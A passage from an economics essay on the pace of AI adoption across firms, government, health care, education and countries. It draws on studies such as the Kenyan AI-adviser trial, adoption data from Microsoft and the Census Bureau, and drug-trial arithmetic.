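Other inventions spread slowly because they weren't good enough yet. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, but it only moved back and forth, which was fine for pumping water but useless for turning a mill. Farmers in the American Wheat Belt adopted tractors in the 1920s, but Corn Belt farmers took another two decades, largely because early tractors suited only a narrow range of work. These cases support Patel, since the main thing missing was a better machine. Today's agents probably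 face both kinds of delay, but we can't tell from the history how much each contributes.

### Well-managed firms and the rest

Firms differed widely in productivity long before AI. Chad Syverson reports in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile for productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th.

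Management explains part of this gap. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. The consultants introduced basic practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock, and productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. The owners hadn't adopted these practices earlier mainly because they didn't know about them or doubted they would be profitable. Much the same thing held back the founders in the mapping experiment. The American manufacturers that let such practices lapse when they adopted AI were giving up something valuable.

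If good management helps a firm profit from AI, the leading firms should pull further ahead. Chatterji and colleagues have some evidence for this. They added up each company's past spending on sales, administration and general management, which economists use as a rough measure of organisational know-how. Companies with a higher total per employee in 2021 were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise later. The link was no longer clear when they left out technology and research-heavy industries, so it may partly reflect which industries the companies were in.

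Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI adds less where several layers of hierarchy separate those who set AI policy from those who use the tools. They also think employees need fair access to AI and a reason to use it well. Their argument is sensible, but they don't measure how much these factors matter.

Rinehart, however, concludes from his review of the research that less experienced workers and less capable firms often gain most on individual tasks. This needn't conflict with the other evidence, because a weak firm may get better emails and reports from AI and still lack managers who can turn them into more sales. That would also help explain why results in the Kenyan experiment differed so much among businesses with the same AI adviser.

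The economy could gain substantially even if only the leading firms benefited much from AI. Suppose leading firms produce twice as much per hour as lagging ones, and each group accounts for half of all hours. If AI raises output by 20 per cent at the leaders and 5 per cent at the laggards, total output rises by 15 per cent, because the leaders already produced two thirds of it. But the productivity gap also widens, with the ratio between the two groups rising from 2 to about 2.3.

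### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

AI can do some of the work of adoption, such as rewriting old programs, connecting databases and drafting training material. Amodei told Patel that models could already do much of this, but that somebody still had to tell them to, which took time. Suppose a reorganisation takes 36 months, with 20 spent on technical work and 16 on decisions and negotiations. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster, the total falls to 18 months. Getting it below 16 months would require changing how people make decisions.

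AI might also help firms find uses for AI. The treated founders mostly received information about what other companies had done, which models can supply for very little money. But the founders in the control group had frontier models too, and could have asked them what other companies were doing. Either they didn't ask or they got less useful answers. A later model might suggest changes unprompted if it could see how the firm works, but often it can't, because employees haven't written down what they know. Nielsen adds that employees who use AI without permission hide it from their managers and from one another, so the firm doesn't learn from what they discover.

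Better models could lead firms to redesign their work sooner. Demirer, Horton and colleagues expect the larger, longer-run effects of AI to come from reorganising production rather than from speeding up existing tasks. Demirer and Horton show in an earlier version that the sudden gains in their theory can come from such a redesign. For example, a firm with no reason to redesign a procedure around a model that needs checking after every step may gain a strong reason when a model needs checking only at the end.

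But rapid progress also gives firms a reason to wait. If a redesign takes two years and a new model appears every few months, the firm may end up with procedures built around weaknesses that newer models no longer have. A manager who expects this may sensibly buy the tool and postpone the redesign, which would produce the heavier use and flat profits that McKinsey found.

A firm that adopts AI late can still improve as fast as the leading firms. If AI let the leaders raise output per hour by 10 per cent a year, a firm that was always two years behind would also gain 10 per cent a year, and its output per hour would stay about 17 per cent below theirs. It would fall further behind only if the delay grew, for instance because each new model required the firm to start another redesign before it had finished the last one.

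## Government, health care and education

A company that falls far behind its rivals eventually loses customers, but a tax office or a state university can fall 20 years behind and keep most of its funding. Cowen's argument that growth will be slow relies heavily on his guess that government, health care, education and non-profits make up half of the American economy.

### How large the slow sectors are

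Most of Cowen's separate guesses are close to the official figures, but the sectors overlap.

| Sector | Cowen's guess | Official share of GDP | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchases | 18% | 17.5% (third quarter of 2026) | Include public schools and veterans' hospitals |
| Health spending | Almost 20% | 18.0% (2024) | Includes veterans' hospitals and non-profit hospitals |
| Education | 6–7% | Not listed separately | Mostly public schools, which are also in the first row |
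| Non-profits | No figure | 5.3% (2024) | Mostly hospitals and universities |

The government share comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2026), and the health share comes from the *NHE Fact Sheet* published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The non-profit share is based on the $1.55 trillion in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross value added* (2025). These shares and Cowen's guess for education add up to about 47 per cent. But that total counts a public-school teacher under both government and education, and a nurse at a non-profit hospital under both health care and non-profits.

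Subtracting Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, as well would be a mistake, because what they buy isn't in the government row. Federal, state and local governments financed 47 per cent of health spending in 2024, according to the California Health Care Foundation's *National Health Spending Almanac* (2026), but the Bureau of Economic Analysis classifies what the two programmes buy as consumer spending. They amount to about 7 per cent of GDP, so subtracting them would make the slow sectors look much too small.

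Using value added, which is roughly the wages and profits each industry generates, avoids the double counting. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026) puts government at 11.2 per cent of GDP in the third quarter of 2025, and private education, health care and social assistance at 8.7 per cent, including non-profit hospitals and universities. Together they make up about 20 per cent. Churches and civic groups come under "other services", a category that also includes hairdressers and repair shops and totals only 2.1 per cent of GDP. The corrected figure is therefore 20 to 22 per cent, less than half of Cowen's.

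Value added leaves out what these sectors buy from others, such as drugs and fighter jets. If slow hospitals and ministries also hold back their suppliers, total spending is the better measure. Government purchases and health spending total 35.5 per cent of GDP. Private education and the remaining non-profits might add three or four points, while removing the health care that governments provide themselves, which is counted in both, would take off one or two. The result is 35 to 40 per cent, closer to Cowen's figure but still below it.

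In a later interview, Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, Cowen put the "massively inefficient" part of the economy at at least 40 per cent and maybe 50. But he now included only the worst parts of health care and "a lot of" higher education, so the share should have been smaller than before.

The correction matters to Cowen's argument. If half of the economy grows by 1 per cent a year and the rest by 5 per cent, the whole grows by 3 per cent. If the slow part is only a fifth of the economy, that rises to 4.2 per cent. But cost disease would increase the slow part's share over time, and Cowen thinks health care alone could reach 30 to 40 per cent of GDP.

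### What slows them down

Government departments usually have to invite bids and justify their choice to the losers. In the United States, a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to decide. Budgets are usually annual, so a department that finds a useful tool in March may have no money for it until the next budget. Software that handles government data also needs a security authorisation.

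Departments are also liable for their decisions in a way that most companies are not. Someone who loses a benefit can appeal, and the department then has to give reasons. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government automatically compared people's welfare claims with an average of their annual income, and nobody checked the results. Between 2015 and 2019 it demanded money from more than 400,000 people, many of whom owed nothing. The calculation was simple arithmetic, and using a more capable model would not have made the scheme lawful. A Royal Commission (2023) examined how the scheme had lasted so long.

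A new drug has to pass trials, and the law generally allows only licensed people to diagnose and prescribe. An AI model can't hold a licence or pay damages, so a doctor has to sign off on its work, and the doctor's time limits how much the model can do. Regulators can change this. In January 2026, Utah let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor's approval, once doctors had checked the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

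Under universities' shared governance, professors collectively control the curriculum, so administrators can't order a change on their own. American universities also need accreditation from an outside body before their students can get federal aid, and that body may have to approve major changes to a degree.

However, the main problem may be a lack of knowledge rather than governance. Cowen told Sana's founder, Joel Hellermark, that nobody yet knows how to redesign a college curriculum around AI, and that his own ideas were mostly untested. If so, a committee that decided faster would still be making an uninformed decision.

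### Which delays protect people

Some delays produce information. During a year of a drug trial, doctors learn whether patients get better and what side effects they suffer, but nobody learns anything while an application sits in a queue for a year. A security review can catch a dangerous flaw, but if ten agencies each review the same software in the same way, the last nine reviews probably add little.

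The COVID-19 vaccines show how much of the usual delay is avoidable. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Pfizer's vaccine in December, after a trial with more than 43,000 participants. Companies overlapped stages that they normally complete one after another, and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. They still ran large trials, which finished quickly because so many people were catching the virus. Researchers testing a drug for a slow disease would still have to wait for it to progress.

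People disagree most about how much evidence a regulator should demand. Critics of the FDA argue that it is too cautious because the public notices patients harmed by bad drugs but not those who die waiting for good ones. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after its outside advisers voted that the evidence was inadequate. Some patient groups welcomed the decision, but few patients got the drug, and its maker dropped it in 2024. Defenders of the usual standard of evidence say the case shows that the standard protects people.

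In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat tried to calculate how strict the standard for drug approval should be by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They found the usual statistical threshold too strict for deadly diseases with few treatments and too lax for some milder ones. People who think the FDA is too strict and people who think it is too lax could therefore both be right, about different drugs. The results depend on how the researchers valued each kind of harm, which is partly an ethical question.

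### Faster discovery and more drugs

Suppose it takes 4 years to discover a drug and 8 years to complete trials and get approval. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, discovery takes 0.4 years and the whole process takes 8.4 years instead of 12, which is 1.43 times as fast. Even if discovery were instant, trials and approval would still take 8 years.

Shortening drug development from 12 years to 8.4 brings each drug to patients 3.6 years earlier, but it increases the number of drugs finished per year only temporarily, while the faster projects arrive early. After that, a company that starts one project a month finishes as many projects a year as it did before. A lasting increase in approved drugs requires more candidates to enter trials or more of them to succeed.

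*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (the trade group BIO and its partners, 2021) reports that 52 per cent of drug candidates passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Of those, 29 per cent passed phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, and 58 per cent of that group passed the larger phase 3 trials. Regulators approved 91 per cent of the drugs that remained. Multiplying these rates gives about 8 approved drugs for every 100 candidates.

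If AI doubled the number of drug candidates entering trials from 100 to 200 without improving them, about 16 would win approval, provided that companies could find twice the money, staff and patients. If AI instead raised the success rate in phase 2 from 29 to 45 per cent, about 12 of the original 100 candidates would win approval.

The FDA has no quota and approves most of the drugs that companies submit after successful trials, which undermines Cowen's claim that drug approval would be the bottleneck. Finding a drug that works is harder than getting it approved. Cowen's claim about the trials themselves is stronger. He told Hellermark that researchers won't be able to test most new biological ideas by simulation, and that millions of people will have to learn to run experiments.

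More effective drugs could also shorten trials. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. If researchers recruit 20 patients a month, a trial of 800 takes 40 months to fill and a trial of 200 takes 10. The need to check for rare side effects limits how much trials can shrink. To be 95 per cent confident that a serious side effect strikes fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers have to observe about 3,000 patients without seeing it.

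There is some evidence that AI produces better drug candidates. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) counted 21 successes among 24 completed phase 1 trials, well above the usual rate, and 4 among 10 in phase 2. If those rates held and the later stages stayed at their historical averages, 100 candidates would yield about 18 drugs, more than twice as many as usual. But with only ten phase 2 trials, the true phase 2 rate could easily be the usual 29 per cent, and many of the molecules may have passed phase 1 because they acted on parts of the body that earlier drugs had already shown to be safe to target.

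Individual drugs since then have had mixed results. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease, and had a candidate ready for preclinical testing within about 18 months. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a phase 2a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by an average of 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. Those groups had only 18 and 17 patients, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the result. The paper was published more than four years after Insilico chose the molecule.

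In May 2025 Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its most advanced candidate when longer-term data failed to confirm early signs of benefit. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. The drug's designers used physical simulation along with machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends on the definition.

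### High-stakes uses and fast adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that high-stakes uses of AI spread slowly because errors can cause serious harm. They examined about 50 cases where machine learning was used to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models are harder to test, since developers can't anticipate every situation in which the models will be used. Developers also can't learn from mistakes as quickly when each mistake may injure someone.

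Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected.

The New Lines Institute (2026) similarly expects safety-critical work to keep limiting what machine learning adds to the economy. It stresses that people can't easily interpret the models or intervene in their workings during use. Even *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts their points about slow diffusion in such fields but rejects their larger view that AI is a normal technology.

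The 50 uses are weaker evidence than the sepsis tool. Complex models are often barely better than simple ones at predicting how someone's life will turn out, so courts and insurers may have kept the old methods because the new ones offered little benefit.

AI software that listens to consultations and drafts the medical record seems to be a clear counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025), Tierney and colleagues report that 7,260 doctors at the Permanente Medical Group in California used it for about 2.6 million visits in little more than a year. Few tools have spread through medicine so quickly. But the task is less risky than the setting, because the doctor was in the room and is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits this case if we apply it to the task rather than to the whole sector.

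The measured gains are small. Tierney and colleagues estimate that the software saved 15,791 hours, or 22 seconds a visit. Lukac and colleagues (2025) tested two products in a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. One cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10 per cent compared with a control group, and the other made no clear difference (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*). If notes take a third of a doctor's day, a 10 per cent cut frees about 3 per cent of it. Doctors may still value the software because it lets them look at the patient instead of a screen.

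Breast-cancer screening in Sweden is a harder test, since a missed tumour can kill. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI sorted the scans so that most needed only one radiologist. AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, and they found 29 per cent more cancers. The trial began in 2021, but the researchers published the final results only in January 2026 because they had to wait to see how many cancers appeared between screenings. Slightly fewer appeared in the AI group, though the difference could be due to chance. The long wait supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes time, but the trial's evidence could persuade other countries to adopt the method sooner.

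The British civil service adopted AI quickly for office work. In the last three months of 2024 it gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 officials in 12 organisations. This was possible because departments already had contracts with Microsoft, the tool worked inside programs such as Word and Outlook, and files stayed in systems that had already passed security checks. Officials could also read its output before using it. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reports that users estimated they saved 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of their working time.

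The Department for Business and Trade (2025) evaluated its own 1,000 Copilot licences more sceptically and observed some staff at work. Those staff wrote summaries and reports faster and better with Copilot. They made slides faster but worse, and analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less well. The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. The US government removed most of the obstacle of price when it bought ChatGPT for its agencies in August 2025 at $1 per agency for a year, but the low price is not evidence of what officials achieve with the tool.

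Even the FDA has moved quickly. In May 2025 its commissioner, Marty Makary, ordered the whole agency to start using AI by the end of June, and the agency launched an assistant called Elsa four weeks early. It ran Elsa in a secure government cloud, and human reviewers stayed responsible for decisions. Some reviewers told CNN in July that Elsa had invented studies. At the launch the agency offered anecdotes about single tasks rather than measured review times. A standard review takes about ten months, so even an instant review would only shorten the 12-year drug project to a little over 11 years.

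Schools also have tasks that a professional can check. *ChatGPT in Lesson Preparation* (Roy and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 259 science teachers in England. Those who used ChatGPT with a short guide spent 31 per cent less time preparing lessons, saving about 25 minutes a week. A panel that didn't know which lessons involved AI saw no difference in quality.

Effects on learning take longer to see. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Compared with a control group, students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly but scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. A school that looked only at practice results would have chosen the wrong tool,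 so a term of testing would have been worthwhile.

Students have started using AI without waiting for it to be tested. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, 92 per cent of British undergraduates said they used AI, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. Patients can likewise ask a chatbot about their symptoms. These uses can be high-stakes, and they spread quickly because no institution has to approve them. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that AI companions and their harms took most observers by surprise. Students will keep using AI even if their university holds up its teachers by spending three years on an AI policy.

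## How adoption differs between countries

Economists who study how technologies spread measure the adoption lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, separately from the intensity of use, which is how much the country uses the technology after it arrives. A student in Nairobi can open a new chatbot on the same day as a student in London, so the adoption lag is the same in both countries. But if she can afford only a few short questions a week while he has an agent working for him all day, the intensity of use is far lower in Kenya.

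### Two centuries of earlier technologies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) also examined how intensively countries used each technology, and covered 25 technologies, from spinning spindles to the internet, in 139 countries.

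Historical records often begin after a technology arrived, so the researchers infer the date from the shape of its growth. In simplified form, the logarithm of a country's use, y, follows

y = a + bt + c × ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The expression in brackets is therefore the number of years since arrival. Its logarithm rises by 2.3 between the first year and the tenth but by only 0.2 between the 41st and the 50th. If a country's curve is still flattening quickly, the technology must have arrived recently. The height of the curve, a, then indicates how intensively the country uses the technology, once the researchers have allowed for national income and the date of arrival.

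This method assumes the curve bends the same way everywhere. When Comin and Mestieri let the bend vary, they found no clear difference from the common shape in 94 per cent of cases. But only 65 per cent of the curves gave plausible and precise estimates in the first place, mostly because the others lacked data from the early years.

The average lag was 42 years, and the average country used a technology 47 per cent as intensively as Western countries did. Both figures changed a great deal over time. The trend lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted imply these typical values:

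| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere, compared with the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

New technologies once reached poor countries about 42 years later than rich ones, and that lag shrank to about four years, but the difference in how much countries used them grew. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within a few years of each other. Yet average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times the level elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the spread of technology accounts for about three quarters of that increase, with late arrival mattering more in the nineteenth century and low use in the twentieth. The model doesn't explain why poorer countries used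 technologies less.

Recent data seem to show the gap in use closing, but this may partly reflect how use is measured. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, extended the list to 31 technologies. The average lag for 4G mobile networks was two years, and developing countries used 4G 35 per cent more intensively than advanced ones, but the 4G data count everyone who lives within reach of the network, including people without a phone. For personal computers, where the data count actual machines, the average country was still at about half the advanced level.

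### Who uses AI now

Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. It divides countries into a "Global North" and a "Global South", roughly the richer and poorer countries. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

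| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |

The gap in AI adoption between the Global North and South has widened from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. In early 2026, adoption rose by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 in the South, which IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026) describes as growing more than twice as fast. Relative to where each group started, adoption grew by 11 per cent in the North and 9 per cent in the South, and the North's rate has stayed between 1.75 and 1.8 times the South's throughout. A gap in percentage points normally widens while a technology is still new in both places, so these figures don't show whether the South will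 catch up or level off at a lower rate.

If the South keeps gaining 0.8 points a quarter, it will reach the North's early 2025 level in about two more years. That would be a lag of a little over three years, which is very short by historical standards. Because the South has far more people, the shares in the table imply that about two thirds of the world's AI users already live there.

Income explains only part of the pattern. Singapore reached 64.3 per cent in the second quarter, while the United States, home to most of the frontier labs, ranked 21st with 33 per cent. In the first quarter South Africa, at 23.1 per cent, was slightly ahead of Japan, at 22.5 per cent. The United Arab Emirates comes first in every edition. IT之家 reports its latest share as 70.1 per cent and the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) as 73.3 per cent, but the lower figure is the same as the previous quarter's, so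 IT之家 may have repeated it by mistake.

Microsoft's measure is a poor guide to how much people use AI, because it counts anyone who visits one of 19 AI tools even once as a user, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*. Newsbeast's *Δύο ταχυτήτων ο πλανήτης στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that the data come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft products and only partly cover Apple devices. Microsoft adjusts for this, but the adjustment matters most in poorer countries, where many people go online only by phone. Newsbeast also reports that there are no solid data for Russia, Iran or China. Microsoft's estimate for China was 16.4 per cent, but official Chinese statistics put the share much higher. China has more than a fifth of the South's working-age people, so if its true share were twice Microsoft's estimate, the South's average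 would rise by three or four percentage points.

The Anthropic Economic Index comes closer to measuring intensity because it counts conversations rather than people. The September 2025 edition divided each country's share of conversations with Claude by its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore scored about 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore's use per person was therefore about 17 times India's, whereas in Microsoft's data Singapore's share of users is only four times the average for the South. We would expect such a difference if heavy use varies more between countries than occasional use does. But the index covers only Claude, which is especially popular with programmers, and leaves out countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, including China and Russia.

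World Bank researchers Liu, Huang and Wang estimated in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2025) that 24 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. Because these figures cover only people who are already online, a lack of internet access can't be the whole explanation for the gap. The estimates come from website traffic, so they miss people who use only the phone app, as well as users of rival products.

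### Why AI arrives quickly but heavy use may not follow

Chatbots rely mostly on devices and infrastructure that already existed. Electricity required power stations and a wire to every building, but a chatbot can reach anyone with a phone and a data connection, even if the computers that run it are in another country. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* says that more than 1.2 billion people used AI tools within three years, a faster spread than that of the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone. The comparison favors AI, because its users had already bought the devices and connections they needed, whereas the earlier technologies could spread only as people bought them.

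Nearly half the world lacks the basics for using AI tools, according to Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption rises quickly but benefits remain unequal*. If the same share of working-age people lacks them, more than a third of those who could use AI already do.

Better models can remove the language barrier to adoption without any help from the country concerned. JC's *Revolução da IA acelera em ritmo desigual* (2026) reports that AI models' accuracy on Japanese professional exams rose from about 50 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Twelve of the 15 countries where adoption grew fastest in percentage terms were in Asia. Progress in many African languages will be harder because developers have much less text to train on.

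Cost limits heavy use much more than occasional use. In late August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used agents costing about $600 a day. Otis, Clarke and colleagues surveyed 640 small businesses in Kenya for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), and 95 per cent of them made a profit of about $340 a month or less. Even if prices fell by 90 per cent, one day of the researcher's usage would cost any of those businesses at least five days' profit. A country can rent computing power abroad instead of building data centres, but it then competes for scarce capacity with customers who can pay more.

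A country's gain from AI also depends on its mix of industries. Suppose AI doubles the speed of office work and does nothing for farming, building or driving. If office work takes up 40 per cent of working time in one country and 10 per cent in another, the formula for one fast step in a longer job gives a gain of 25 per cent in the first and 5 per cent in the second. The gains would differ even if both countries had the same model, the same prices and equally skilled office workers.

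### Whether cheap models catch up

Poorer countries would need to spend much less if cheap models became nearly as good as expensive ones. Neil Thompson, director of the research group MIT FutureTech, argues this in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. He compares two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on a model. One multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year, the historical rate, and the other never spends more than $1,000 a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold a year. The cheap model's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the expensive model's about 14-fold.

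Thompson expects the gap in performance to widen at first and then narrow, because each increase in computing power helps less than the last. For example, suppose both models start with 100 avoidable errors on a test, and each doubling of effective compute removes a tenth of those that remain. After three years the expensive model makes 30 errors and the cheap one 54, a gap of 24. After ten years they make about 2 and 13, a gap of 11.

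For a task such as translating a letter, this is good news, since a cheap model only has to become good enough. But in the same example, the cheap model goes from making 1.8 times as many errors as the expensive one to making seven times as many. For an agent that must get hundreds of steps right in a row, the ratio of their errors matters more than the gap, because an agent that makes a seventh of the errors can work about seven times as long before its first mistake.

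Thompson also assumes that both developers get the same improvements in methods. But labs keep many of their methods secret, and Gundlach and others found that pretraining methods improved only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. At that rate, the cheap model's effective compute would grow 2.1-fold a year rather than 3.9-fold. His comparison also covers only the cost of building a model, not the cost of running an agent all day.

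### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Even a free model doesn't help everyone who uses it. Otis and colleagues tested this with 640 Kenyan business owners, whom they began recruiting through Facebook ads in May 2023. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. The businesses included poultry farms, fast-food shops and internet cafés.

After three rounds of surveys, the researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners free, unlimited access to an AI assistant through WhatsApp. The assistant ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. It usually answered with three to five practical suggestions, and the researchers had instructed it to tailor them to small Kenyan businesses, for instance by recommending an informal savings group rather than venture capital. The control group received business guides, which earlier research had found to have almost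 no effect. Both groups got regular reminders. Over the next two months, the researchers asked the owners about revenue and profit four times, and 97 per cent responded every time.

On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The largest of the main estimates was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Earlier trials of AI on narrower tasks had found gains of up to about 0.4 standard deviations.

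The average combined two opposite results. Among owners whose businesses had performed above the median before the trial, those with the assistant did about 15 per cent better than those without it, while among owners below the median they did about 8 per cent worse. The loss is statistically clearer than the gain, whose confidence interval just includes zero. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the study, reports a loss of nearly 10 per cent and says that stronger businesses "may have benefited by over 15%".

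Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. A program trained to tell from an owner's messages which group the owner belonged to did no better than chance. But the average owner received about two dozen suggestions and had to choose among them. Weaker owners with the assistant were 12 percentage points more likely than weaker owners without it to mention discounts or advertising. Both can be expensive. For example, a shop that buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 loses half its profit on each sale if it offers a 10 per cent discount, so it has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit.

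Owners of stronger businesses more often reported changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. The researchers planned the comparison of stronger and weaker businesses in advance, but the analysis of owners' choices was exploratory.

The trial suggests that advice helps people more when they can judge it, which is also true of firms within a rich country. Both groups were Kenyan, so it doesn't show that poor countries can't benefit from AI. Young graduates who respond to Facebook advertisements probably find AI easier to use than most Kenyan business owners do. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and this assistant had only the information that owners typed. A newer one could prompt them for their costs and stock before suggesting a discount. That might prevent the worst choices, though owners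 would still have to answer accurately and decide what to do.

### Why knowledge doesn't bring clean water

Cowen's example of clean water involves obstacles that advice can't remove. The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimated that in 2022 only 31 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa had safely managed drinking water, meaning clean water at home whenever they need it. Engineers have known for more than a century how to filter and chlorinate water, but many places lack the money for pipes and treatment plants, or an organisation that can collect fees and keep the system working. *Functionality of Handpump Water Supplies* (Foster et al., 2020) estimated that about one in four handpumps installed in the region was out of order at any given time.

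In the conversation Patel recorded, Cowen said that "we are more in that position than we might like to think", though with different obstacles. He included using strong AI among the things we can't readily do, however much intelligence is available.

Mobile phones are a counterexample, since they spread quickly through the same region. A phone company can put up one mast, serve thousands of people and charge them for each call, whereas a water company has to lay pipes and maintain them for decades before it recovers its costs. AI reaches people the way phones did, but some uses of it also depend on other infrastructure. A trader can use its advice on prices without anything else, but an engineer who uses it to design a better water system still has to get the pipes laid.

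AI could help more if the main obstacle is poor management rather than a lack of money. It could help a water company find leaks, plan repairs and follow up unpaid bills, and the savings could pay for new pipes. But the companies that most need this help may use it badly, like the weaker businesses in the Kenyan trial, whose owners got much the same advice as everyone else but acted on the wrong parts of it.

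## What growth statistics and forecasts show

If AI is making whole economies more productive, the change should eventually appear in national statistics. So far, AI companies' sales, the number of firms using AI and output per hour have grown at very different rates.

| Series | Recent change | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, at an annual rate | From about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026 | Payments from customers worldwide |
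| AI use by American firms | From 18 to 22 per cent in eight months | Firms that used AI in the last two weeks |
| American productivity | Up 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Output per hour in most private businesses |

The figures conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic started from almost nothing and even its annualized revenue of $47 billion is only about 0.14 per cent of American GDP. An annualized figure multiplies a recent month's sales by twelve, so it exceeds actual sales over the past year when a company is growing. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

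Anthropic's revenue rose about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, while the share of firms using AI rose by about a fifth over eight months. New users therefore explain little of the growth. Most of it must have come from customers who spent more, as OpenAI's researchers did when they moved from chatbots to agents, or who switched from a rival lab, which doesn't spread AI any further.

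The adoption figure comes from a Census Bureau survey that counts every firm once, whatever its size. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks the answers down by firm size. Over six surveys up to early October 2026, an average of 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees said they used AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent of firms with fewer than 50. Since the larger firms employ more than half of private-sector workers, perhaps a third of all private-sector workers are at a firm that uses AI.

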